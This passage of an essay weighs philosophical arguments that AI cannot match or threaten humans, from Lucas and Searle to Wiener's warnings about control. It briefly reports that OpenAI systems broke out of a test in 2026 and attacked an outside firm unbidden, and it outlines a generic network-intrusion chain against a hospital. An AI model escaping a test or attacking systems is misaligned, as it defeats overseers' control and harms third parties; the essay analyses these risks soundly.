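The problem is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem says that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. People can be confident that a small textbook system is consistent. But the philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected that a system that captured a whole human mind might be too complicated for anyone to work out its Gödel sentence, let alone see that it was true. Lucas replied that other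 mathematicians and computers could help him. He also argued that people drop their contradictions when they notice them, so human inconsistencies are mistakes rather than something people accept. That is a reason to think people are mostly consistent, but it is far from enough to know that a particular enormous program is consistent.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out his 1994 version. Suppose that a formal system, F, captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F is sound too. F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F, is also sound. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that sentence, although by assumption it can do whatever she can. This is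 a contradiction, so no formal system captures her reasoning.

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks the weakest step is her claim to know that she is sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott illustrates the weakness with Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which contained an error that nobody found until 1890. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that only their "unassailable" beliefs have to be sound. But he doesn't give a clear way to identify those beliefs, and mathematicians in 1885 might well have included Kempe's theorem.

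In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses any finite machine or some problems in arithmetic are absolutely unsolvable.

Even if Lucas is right, his argument gives little reason to worry less about AI risk. He wrote that the issue is not "whether machines or minds are superior, but whether they are the same". He expected machines to outdo people in many respects, and called the question they cannot answer "niggling".

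### What machines have done in mathematics

Penrose's argument is about mathematical understanding, so research mathematics is a natural place to look for a gap between humans and machines. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, with 50 problems, the best system solved about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) is a corrected set of 43 problems, published after Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

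The two scores come from different problem sets, so they aren't strictly comparable. But even if errors had made 42% of the original problems impossible, a score of 5% on the full set would have been less than 9% on the remaining problems. Epoch is independent of OpenAI, so its verdict is better evidence than a company's own announcement.

Other recent results are less well confirmed. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, the same one behind its September claim of a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step, so mathematicians mainly have to confirm that the formal statements in these match what the papers claim. TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the manuscripts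 include a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and that OpenAI warns of possible errors in the results without formal proofs. Those results remain OpenAI's claims until other mathematicians check them.

None of this refutes Lucas or Penrose, who agree that a machine can produce derivations in a formal system, such as Lean proofs. But nearly all the theorems mathematicians publish have proofs of that kind, so a machine could in principle find all those proofs without ever proving its own Gödel sentence.

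### Knowledge that nobody can write down

People can't put much of what they know how to do into words. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based a case against AI on this tacit knowledge. Lowney (2026) recounts in *The Rise of the Machine* that Dreyfus claimed computers could never drive cars. Dreyfus thought the obstacle was that computers need explicit instructions and nobody can turn a driver's skill into instructions, not that driving was too complicated for them.

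Dreyfus's argument was a good one against hand-written programs, but the developers of a trained model don't have to state any rules. Since 2020, Waymo has carried paying passengers around Phoenix, Arizona, in cars with nobody at the wheel. The cars keep to areas that the company has mapped, and remote staff can advise them, so they can't yet drive everywhere a person can. These current limits don't establish Dreyfus's claim that machines will never match human performance.

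The computer scientist Peter Denning extends the argument to trained models in his book *Turing's Mistake* (2026). According to the publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, he lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that machine learning cannot capture: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. A computer can process only what is physically encoded in a form it can recognise. Nobody knows what to measure in a human body to reveal tacit knowledge, so nobody can encode it, and Denning concludes that machines will never have it. He points to Cyc, a project that spent 40 years writing down common sense and accumulated 25 million entries, which were not enough to turn software into an expert.

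Cyc is strong evidence that people can't write down their common sense, but a machine may not need them to. Developers can train a model to steer using camera footage and a record of how drivers turned the wheel, neither of which describes a driver's know-how. Denning himself expects neural networks to develop tacit knowledge of their own, which people won't be able to read. If they do, machines could get the same results in a different way. He also says a robot could never grasp how a violinist feels while playing. He may be right, but that is a claim about experience, and someone listening to a recording hears only the performance.

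Denning predicts that language models will never achieve thought that nobody can distinguish from human thought, which he takes to be the aim of the Turing test. But in Jones and Bergen's five-minute typed chats, judges already picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual human. A longer and more searching test might still support Denning.

### Systems too complex to model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is impossible, defending the thesis of their earlier book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They say that computers run algorithms, which carry out mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a living body in a natural and social environment, a complex system whose parts constantly evolve and affect one another. Mathematics can model such systems only partly and for limited purposes, so they conclude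 that no program will ever reproduce what these systems do.

The formal part of Landgrebe and Smith's case concerns ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example in which a coin toss multiplies a gambler's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round. The average of the two is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a gambler who wins half her tosses multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, every two rounds. If she starts with $100, she has about 52 cents after 100 rounds. The average over all possible gamblers is about $13,000, with most of the total wealth going to a lucky few. Landgrebe and Smith think real complex systems are harder still, because they lack the game's regular pattern.

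This matters for machine learning because a model's error rate on past data reliably predicts its future error rate only if future cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings never have a fixed distribution, so good results on past data don't guarantee good results in the future.

That is true, but a model can succeed without a guarantee. A doctor's training doesn't guarantee success with next year's patients either. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who say that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, so they accept that at least one physical system can do so. Nobody gave the brain a mathematical model of itself or of the world. Landgrebe and Smith assume that engineers can match a complex system's performance only by modelling that system, but chess programs beat every grandmaster without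 modelling a grandmaster's brain.

Their argument works better against copying a brain by simulating its physics, which developers of language models aren't trying to do. They point out that the simulation would need the starting state of about 10^26 particles and of the surroundings that the brain exchanges energy and information with, and nobody could measure all that.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines won't cope with text sequences that aren't in their training material. Taken literally, this has already proved false, since most messages of a few sentences are new and language models answer them every day. If they mean unfamiliar kinds of situation, Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are evidence against the prediction too, although a game with fixed rules is much more predictable than a business or a war.

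Landgrebe and Smith also distrust benchmark scores, with some reason. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models try to fix real software problems. The auditors examined 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some reference solutions from memory. Memorised answers make a model look better than it is, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes it look worse. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks don't prove their thesis, because failing to establish an ability doesn't show that it is missing.

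### A proof about learning

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have a mathematical proof that nobody can build human-like AI by learning from data in any realistic amount of time. In their terms the problem is intractable. A solution may exist, but the resources needed to find it grow astronomically as situations become more complex.

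They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her data are pairs, each consisting of a situation and something a human might do in it. She has to find a program A, within a size limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a human might show in s. The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking at random, and ε(n) is a small margin that can't shrink too quickly as the length n of the situation's description increases. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better.

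The proof connects her task to another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given examples with yes-or-no labels, someone must determine whether a short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. They are promised that one of these is true. An earlier proof showed that this problem has no fast solution, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that the same holds for a large family of hard problems. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could run it on the labelled examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

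Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to Perfect-vs-Chance data, which can follow almost any pattern that a fast program can generate. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players' moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method could exploit such structure and still fail on arbitrary data.

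Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would imply that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, is intractable, yet computers have done this successfully since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The proof establishes only that no method can learn every learnable pattern, which computer scientists had known for decades. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is possible, but his objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands.

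van Rooij and colleagues predict that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations, and that anyone who finds one very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. The odd errors in the potemkin experiments fit the prediction. But Dr. Ingenia only has to beat chance, and language models plainly do that in ordinary conversation, where a random string of letters is almost never a plausible reply. Defenders of the theorem could answer that it concerns how the cost grows, and that ordinary conversation is still too simple to show the effect. It would then be hard to say what result could ever count against it.

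### Where machines still fall short

The sceptics' best evidence now comes from experiments. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further computing power for experiments, and web access. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

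Reviewers rejected both agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults on rented computers, and the authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable. But the agents gave up on good ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting a change in data, then concluded that no such method could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

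Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw much the same failures. They acknowledge that the study covers only two papers, that the graders knew an AI had written the submissions, and that some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since. Still, the study is direct evidence of a weakness in judgement that automatically scored tests would miss. It also shows how hard such limits are to predict. Before the results came in, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but engineering turned out to be the agents' strength.

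Reliability is another weakness. METR's measurements of Claude Opus 4.6 showed that a model's time horizon can be far shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. Kirgis and colleagues add that leading models remain poor at judging whether they have succeeded, even as they succeed more often. An employee who reports their failures is much easier to work with than one who doesn't notice them.

Physical skill may be the hardest gap to close. No company appears to sell a robot that could repair the plumbing in a house it had never seen. Developers had a vast supply of text to train on, but there is no comparable record of what skilled hands feel and do. Landgrebe and Smith say nobody could ever supply the data for this practical intelligence. That seems too strong, because robots can produce data by practising, and driverless cars now work even though driving was once an example of the same kind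 of skill.

### Ruling out danger in a single field

A machine that failed at research and plumbing could still be very good at breaking into computers. A proof that this is impossible would have to define success by the result, since an intruder doesn't need to behave like a human, and show that real computer systems are hard to break into. As Guerzhoy's objection illustrates, a problem can be intractable in general while many of the actual cases are easy, and an attacker can choose the easy ones.

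The proof would also have to cover methods whose built-in assumptions happen to suit the task, and methods that learn by trial and error instead of by copying people. It would have to rule out even occasional success, because an attacker with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 95% chance of getting in at least once in 300 attempts. Because human intruders do succeed, the proof would have to identify something they use that no machine could have or replace.

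None of the four arguments rules out capable machines that fall short of general human performance. Lucas accepts that a machine could simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and denies only that one machine could simulate every piece. Landgrebe and Smith deny that machines will achieve AGI, but accept that partial models can work. Van Rooij and colleagues extend their result to broad abilities such as language and reasoning, but treat systems for a single field, such as chess programs, separately. Denning expects networks of AI agents to remain below human level and still be "quite capable of creating severe problems for humans". He considers them a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines.

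## Does a machine need to understand to be dangerous?

Denning thinks machines could do people serious harm without ever matching them. Searle, who devised the Chinese room, argued that people needn't fear superintelligent computers rising up against them, because a computer has no mind and so can't want to destroy anybody. He made this argument in "What Your Computer Can't Know" (*The New York Review of Books*, October 2014), a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and one other book.

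### Searle's argument

The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains the distinction behind the essay. Mountains and molecules exist whatever anyone thinks, while money and marriage exist only because people treat certain things as money and certain couples as married. Searle puts a machine's computation in the same class as money. The circuits really do switch voltages, but the switching counts as arithmetic or chess only because people interpret it that way.

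Searle applies this to Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov. He says that to play chess, Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing and that a knight was threatening his queen. Deep Blue was conscious of nothing, so in Searle's view it did not literally play chess. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, quotes him at length.

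Searle grants that behaviour is enough for many purposes. If a computer can fly an aeroplane, nobody needs to care whether it is conscious. But a superintelligence that destroyed people out of malice would need real malice, and he thinks that requires consciousness. In his view, computers have no beliefs, desires or motivations, so the prospect of their killing everyone "all by themselves" is "not a real danger".

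His reassurance covers only computers that run programs, and only harm that no person directed them to cause. He finds it easy to imagine someone programming robots to kill every human they recognised. He also leaves open that a machine might be conscious if it duplicated the causal powers of a brain, as an artificial heart duplicates the pumping of a real one.

### The replies

Bostrom had already said in the book that his argument didn't depend on any of this. As MIRI points out, he defines superintelligence without taking a position on consciousness. In a footnote, he adds that he makes no assumption about whether such a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about things. He believes it could, but calls the question irrelevant to the book's concerns. Searle's review mentions neither passage.

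Bostrom's case does not require malice. He imagines a machine like Deep Blue that arranges physical objects instead of chess pieces. MIRI suggests picturing yourself trapped on a human-sized board, where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that will crush you if it lands on your square. Knowing which moves Deep Blue tends to make and how good it is at winning would be more urgent than knowing whether it "really" plays chess.

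MIRI also gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 when faulty code made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes. The case is good evidence that a program can do damage without a motive, but weak evidence for anything worse, because the code did nothing to stop people from switching it off.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines that someone hands you a program and asks whether it threatens humanity. You analyse the code and find that, when run, it will form and carry out a plan that ends in the destruction of the human race, much as a chess program forms and carries out a plan to beat its opponent. Then you learn that running the code also produces consciousness. Russell says this should make no difference to your prediction, because you based it on the code, and he concludes that the concern is "competence, not consciousness".

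That argument is convincing for a program that can already carry out such a plan, but it doesn't show that anyone could write one without also producing consciousness or understanding. Russell asserts that no behaviour requires consciousness, but he says in the same paragraph that "we really do know nothing" about the subject, so he has little support for the assertion. MIRI is more careful and allows that an AI might need human-like consciousness to plan as well as people do.

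Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence with fire in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone caught in a forest fire burns whether or not they know the chemistry of combustion, and they argue that people's failure to define intelligence likewise won't protect them from it. Searle's point is slightly different, because it concerns what the machine lacks. The comparison still partly applies to his point, since a fire doesn't understand anything either. But a machine that could defeat people would need some way of adjusting to their plans, which a fire doesn't have.

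Häggström, in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, starts from Searle's concession that a program could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. The duplicate would contain structures that function like beliefs and desires, even if they aren't real ones. Häggström calls them z-beliefs and z-desires, the z standing for "zombie". People acquire new desires, so the duplicate must be able to acquire new z-desires, and one of these could be to wipe out humanity.

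Häggström gives chess programs as a more modest example. A program adjusts the values it gives to different positions by playing many fast games against itself. It may end up favouring positions with both rooks on the same file, though no programmer told it to, and it will then move its rooks there. Its human opponent loses just the same whether we call this play or z-play. This is a good answer to Searle, since calling the program's desire fake doesn't change its moves. But Häggström hasn't shown that a machine would come to z-want anything as extreme as human extinction. That depends on how machines acquire goals.

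Searle's example of an artificial heart can also be used against his argument. Writing in The Hedgehog Review, O'Gorman observes that such a heart doesn't skip a beat in a moment of terror. It duplicates a real heart in only one respect, though a very important one. A machine might likewise duplicate only the parts of human thought that get things done, which are the parts that matter to anyone in its way.

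Searle's essay says that for people trying to build an artificial brain, inner processes matter and behaviour alone is irrelevant. That may be right for them, but Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replies that the reverse is true for safety. He argues that driverless cars are dangerous because of what they do, and that Google has gone to great lengths to make its cars safe without first asking whether they are conscious.

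### Is the quarrel only about a word?

Perhaps Searle and Bostrom just mean different things by "intelligent". Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), gives a way to check. He begins with a puzzle from the philosopher William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel circles the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing from the squirrel's north to its east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. People who agree on how the man and the squirrel move can disagree only about what the phrase means.

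Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some term means. To test for this he recommends a "method of elimination":

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Using the words that remain, look for a claim that the parties still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute.
3. If you find one, argue about that instead. If you can't, the dispute was probably verbal.

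Two people can argue over whether Pluto is a planet while agreeing about its size, its orbit and everything else, but if they argue over whether a suspect is a murderer, they probably disagree about what he did, such as whether he used the knife.

The method can fail when a word is so basic that no other words can express the disagreement. Chalmers thinks such words are rare. "Conscious" might be one, but "intelligent" clearly isn't, given how many definitions of it people have written. Philosophers haven't agreed on exactly what makes a dispute merely verbal, and *Merely Verbal Disputes* (Jenkins, 2013) finds problems with several accounts. The test is still useful without a perfect definition.

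Yudkowsky makes a related suggestion in *Disguised Queries*, a 2008 essay on the website Read the Sequences. Workers in a factory sort blue, egg-shaped objects called bleggs from red cubes called rubes. One day a purple egg arrives. The factory sorts the objects because bleggs usually contain vanadium and rubes usually contain palladium, so the useful question is whether this one contains vanadium. Once the workers know that, they don't need to settle what to call it. In the same way, a school choosing a tutoring program and a hospital worried about hackers might both ask whether a system is intelligent, but want to know different things.

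Chalmers also suggests giving each meaning its own number. Intelligence-1 could be the ability to achieve goals in many settings, and intelligence-2 a grasp of what words and symbols mean. Searle could agree that a future machine had a great deal of intelligence-1, and Bostrom could grant, for the sake of argument, that it had no intelligence-2. Much of their disagreement would then disappear. They would still disagree about the causal question of whether a machine with only intelligence-1 could do enormous harm that no person had ordered.

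### An attack on a hospital

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computer network and locks the patient records. The steps of such an attack show which properties matter. An intruder usually starts by finding a machine reachable from outside and getting in through a software flaw or a stolen password. The intruder then searches for more passwords, moves from computer to computer until one of them gives control of the whole network, and scrambles the files. Most of these steps suit an AI agent, which works by repeatedly issuing commands and reading the responses.

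| Property | Does the attack need it? |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of software flaws | Yes |
| Ability to write commands that work | Yes |
| Keeping track of a plan over many steps | Yes |
| Changing approach when something fails | Yes, unless the network holds no surprises |
| Access to the network | Yes, though this isn't a mental property |
| A target | Yes, but a person can supply it |
| Grasping what the commands mean | Only if the agent can't do the rest without it |
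| Felt experience | Nobody has shown that it does |
| Hatred of the hospital | No |

If a criminal chooses the target, Searle's argument doesn't show that the hospital is safe. He wouldn't claim that it did, since the case is like his example of robots with a murderous programmer. If nobody chooses the target, something else has to lead the agent to it, but that need not be a grudge. The OpenAI systems that broke out of a test in 2026 attacked an outside firm though nobody had told them to.

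Other harms require fewer capabilities. Russell describes the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which he says "aren't particularly intelligent" even by his own goal-based definition. These algorithms can maximise clicks by showing people what they like, or by making their tastes more predictable. People with extreme political views are easier to predict, he argues, so the algorithm learns to push users that way. He blames it for a resurgence of fascism, among other things. That is a large claim, and he doesn't separate the algorithm's effect from everything else that was happening in politics. But the mechanism he describes doesn't require the algorithm to understand politics, or even what a user is.

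### When a lack of understanding might protect people

The sceptic's best answer concerns the table's row on grasping what commands mean. She can accept that harm comes from behaviour and still argue that understanding is one of the causes of competence, so a machine without it won't behave competently for long. It will do well in conditions like those of its training and go wrong elsewhere.

In an example from Russell's book, the bacterium *E. coli* finds food by swimming for longer when the glucose concentration is rising and changing direction more often when it is falling. This usually works, but if someone arranges its surroundings so that every trail of glucose leads to phenol, which poisons it, the bacterium will keep following the trails. The model trained on taxi routes was much more sophisticated, but closing a small share of streets was enough to disrupt it too.

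Some invented numbers show how much this could matter to the hospital. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and the agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right. If one failure ends the attack, the agent has a 0.95^32, or about 19%, chance of completing it. If the agent can retry each failed step once, with the same 95% chance, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole attack succeeds about 92% of the time.

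The second figure assumes that the agent tries something new. An agent that had no idea why a command failed might repeat the mistake, and the extra tries would then add almost nothing. So if a system needs understanding to diagnose its failures, understanding makes it much more dangerous.

Researchers could test this claim by building a practice network, measuring how often agents and human experts take control of it, and then changing it. They could install software that nobody has seen before, give the machines misleading names, or add defenders who respond to the attack. The sceptic should predict that the agents' success rate will fall much further than the experts'. If it does, hospitals have some protection for the time being, though not much if they run the same old software as everyone else. If it doesn't, the agents either understand what they are doing or can manage without understanding,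 and the danger to hospitals is the same in either case.

Searle can't use this argument himself, because in the Chinese room a lack of understanding never shows in the answers.

### Tests that don't ask about understanding

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI systems, has built a test close to the hospital case. It simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to capture, from the first look around to full control. Researchers give a model an attacker's tools and count the steps it completes, without having to decide whether it understands what it is doing. In results published in 2026, newer models got much further than older ones, and the strongest sometimes completed all 32.

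It is hard to complete such a long chain without recovering from some mistakes, so the results are evidence against the idea that these systems fail at the first surprise. They are less informative about the rest of the sceptic's prediction. Unlike a well-guarded bank, the simulated network had no defenders trying to throw the intruder out, and attacking it requires combining known techniques more than inventing new ones.

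Measuring ability directly can also produce reassuring results. People have worried that language models could help beginners make biological weapons, partly because the models do very well on written biology tests. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic material. Some could use language models, and the others had only ordinary internet resources. The main measure was completion of the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the group with language models achieved, compared with 6.6% of the other group. The difference was not statistically significant.

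Those percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The group with language models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though again the differences were not significant. The models also dated from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with the stronger ones released since. Still, the trial is more useful to a worried government than an argument about machine minds would be. The models might have given poor advice, or the novices might have asked poor questions or lacked manual skill, and only some of these explanations concern what a model understands. The people who relied on a search engine, which understands nothing, did about as well as those with language models.

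### Trusting a machine that doesn't understand

A machine's lack of real intelligence can be a reason to worry more, because people may treat it as intelligent anyway. O'Gorman ends his essay in The Hedgehog Review by saying that Searle doesn't reassure him, because people already treat computers as if they had beliefs and desires. He considers this a greater danger than any future machine that really has them. The Savage Minds essay raises much the same worry in discussing lawyers who filed invented cases.

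Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, had it long before either of them. In its best-known version, ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, started typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists thought programs like it could one day treat patients. He was alarmed that such a simple program could so quickly mislead normal people, and he argued that nobody should give computers "tasks that demand wisdom".

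Weizenbaum's argument combines two claims. The first is that people will rely on machines beyond the point where they are reliable. Understanding matters only indirectly to this claim. Doctors rightly trust a thermometer, which understands nothing about fever, because they know when it works and when it doesn't. A fluent program is harder to judge, because people who hear a sensible answer tend to assume the program has the abilities a person would need to give it. The second claim is moral. Weizenbaum thought that a judge or a therapist owes people an understanding that comes from having lived a human life, so a machine would be wrong for the role even if its decisions were just as good. This objection would stand even if machines proved reliable and never harmed anyone.

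The philosopher Daniel Dennett, one of Searle's fiercest critics in the argument about minds, gave a similar warning. He thought that comprehension is built up by degrees from simpler abilities. *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) describes how much "competence without comprehension" there is in nature. Termites build elaborate, well-ventilated mounds though no termite has a plan, much as a computer can do arithmetic without knowing what a number is. Dennett thought that existing AI systems also had competence without comprehension, and that the real danger was that people would overestimate their comprehension and give them authority "far beyond their competence".

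Dennett later compared machines that pose as people to counterfeit money, in "The Problem With Counterfeit People" (*The Atlantic*, 2023). Forged notes harm even people who never receive one, because everyone has to doubt the notes they are given. He thought fake people would damage trust between citizens in the same way. He wanted the law to punish those who make counterfeit people or pass them off as real, and to require marks that reveal a machine as a machine.

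Dennett's worry about counterfeit people would remain even if we stopped calling machines intelligent, because a counterfeit person only has to be convincing. Jones and Bergen's later experiments suggest that machines have become more convincing since he wrote, which makes this danger greater. His remedy would help people who don't know they are talking to a machine, but it would have done little for Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew that ELIZA was a program.

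Misplaced trust can also make a capable machine more dangerous. The attack on the hospital required access to its network, and an administrator who overrates an agent's judgement may give it the passwords.

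## Does running a program mean staying under control?

An administrator might give an agent the passwords without overrating its judgement. She could reason that it is only a program written by people, so it will do what people told it to do. Briggs reasons in much the same way about computer models. The idea is about a century older than the electronic computer, and some of its defenders knew their machines very well.

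### Lovelace and Samuel

The English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never finished building. He lectured on it in Turin in 1840, and Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer, published an account in French, *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq* (1842). Ada Lovelace's English translation, with her own long notes, appeared the following year.

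In Note G, Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", and that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. The longer passage in Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine* adds that its job was to help people make use of what they already knew. She was warning readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers, not discussing danger. Yet she also foresaw a machine that could write words, make pictures and play music, according to the University of Oslo Library.

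Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who had written a program that learned to play checkers, used the same idea to argue against fearing machines. In September 1960 he replied in the journal *Science* to a warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the core of the reply. Samuel wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, only what people put into it comes out. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who denied this had to believe either that magic exists or that people are as mechanical as machines.

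Samuel's argument allows for a machine that does something its programmer never thought of. A route planner that sends a driver down an unfamiliar lane has formed a subsidiary intention in his sense, and it is still serving the driver. A critic therefore has to show that something derived from the programmer's intentions can go against them, not just that it can be new.

### Surprise, and understanding that comes too late

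Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, ten years before Samuel wrote. He considered the complaint that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not carefully worked out what they would do. He thought the complaint rested on the mistaken assumption, common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. A chess player who knows every rule, for example, can still fail to see that a move will lose the game.

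This reply shows that people may fail to foresee what their machines do, but it doesn't show that people lose control of them. For example, a tax calculator can surprise its owner with the size of the bill, but the owner still controls the calculator.

Turing's remarks on learning machines are more damaging to Lovelace's view. He pointed out that the teacher of such a machine will often know very little about what is going on inside it, though he may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Turing also argued that a machine can learn even though its rules for learning never change, because the lesser rules that govern its day-to-day behaviour do. He compared the fixed rules to the Constitution of the United States.

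Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, discussed control in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the article that provoked Samuel. He thought people dismissed Samuel Butler's old warning about machines because they assumed they could always interfere with anything they made. His main example was Samuel's own checkers program at IBM. The program stopped from time to time to review past games and work out which weighting of factors, such as the number and mobility of the pieces, best matched the games that were won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape" from their makers' completely effective control.

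That conclusion seems too strong for a game of checkers. Samuel wanted the program to win, and he could have switched it off at any time. Wiener's point about speed is better. He accepted that people might in principle understand anything a machine does, but said they might not do so until long after it had finished. If a machine handles information faster than people can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared this to a nerve disease in which patients with sound muscles fall over because they can't feel where their limbs are.

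Wiener also worried about purposes that people state badly. A bottle factory programmed for maximum production could bankrupt its owner by filling his warehouses with bottles nobody would buy. A machine that learned to fight from war games might sacrifice the country to win on points. Both machines would be following their programmers' intentions "as specified in advance", in Samuel's phrase. His account could therefore be correct, but it is reassuring only if people specify what they want.

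Samuel was not persuaded, and years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he was still complaining about Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation". Yet neither man thought that machines would develop a mysterious will of their own. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener described the danger of machines getting the upper hand as "essentially intellectual laziness" on the part of people.

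### What the programmer writes

Samuel's program adjusted the weights on a short list of factors, most of which people had chosen. People choose much less of what today's trained models contain.

A hand-written tax calculator might contain the rule "charge 20% of any income above $10,000". Someone who earns $30,000 owes $4,000. If that figure is wrong, a programmer can find and change the line that produced it.

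Now suppose a programmer wants a program that fits the formula y = wx to some data, and doesn't type in a value for w. The data here are a single point, x = 2 and y = 6. She writes instructions for improving w:

1. Start with w = 1.
2. Multiply w by x to get a prediction, and measure the squared error, (wx − y)².
3. Work out how fast the error changes as w changes. This slope is 2x(wx − y).
4. Subtract 0.1 times the slope from w, and go back to step 2.

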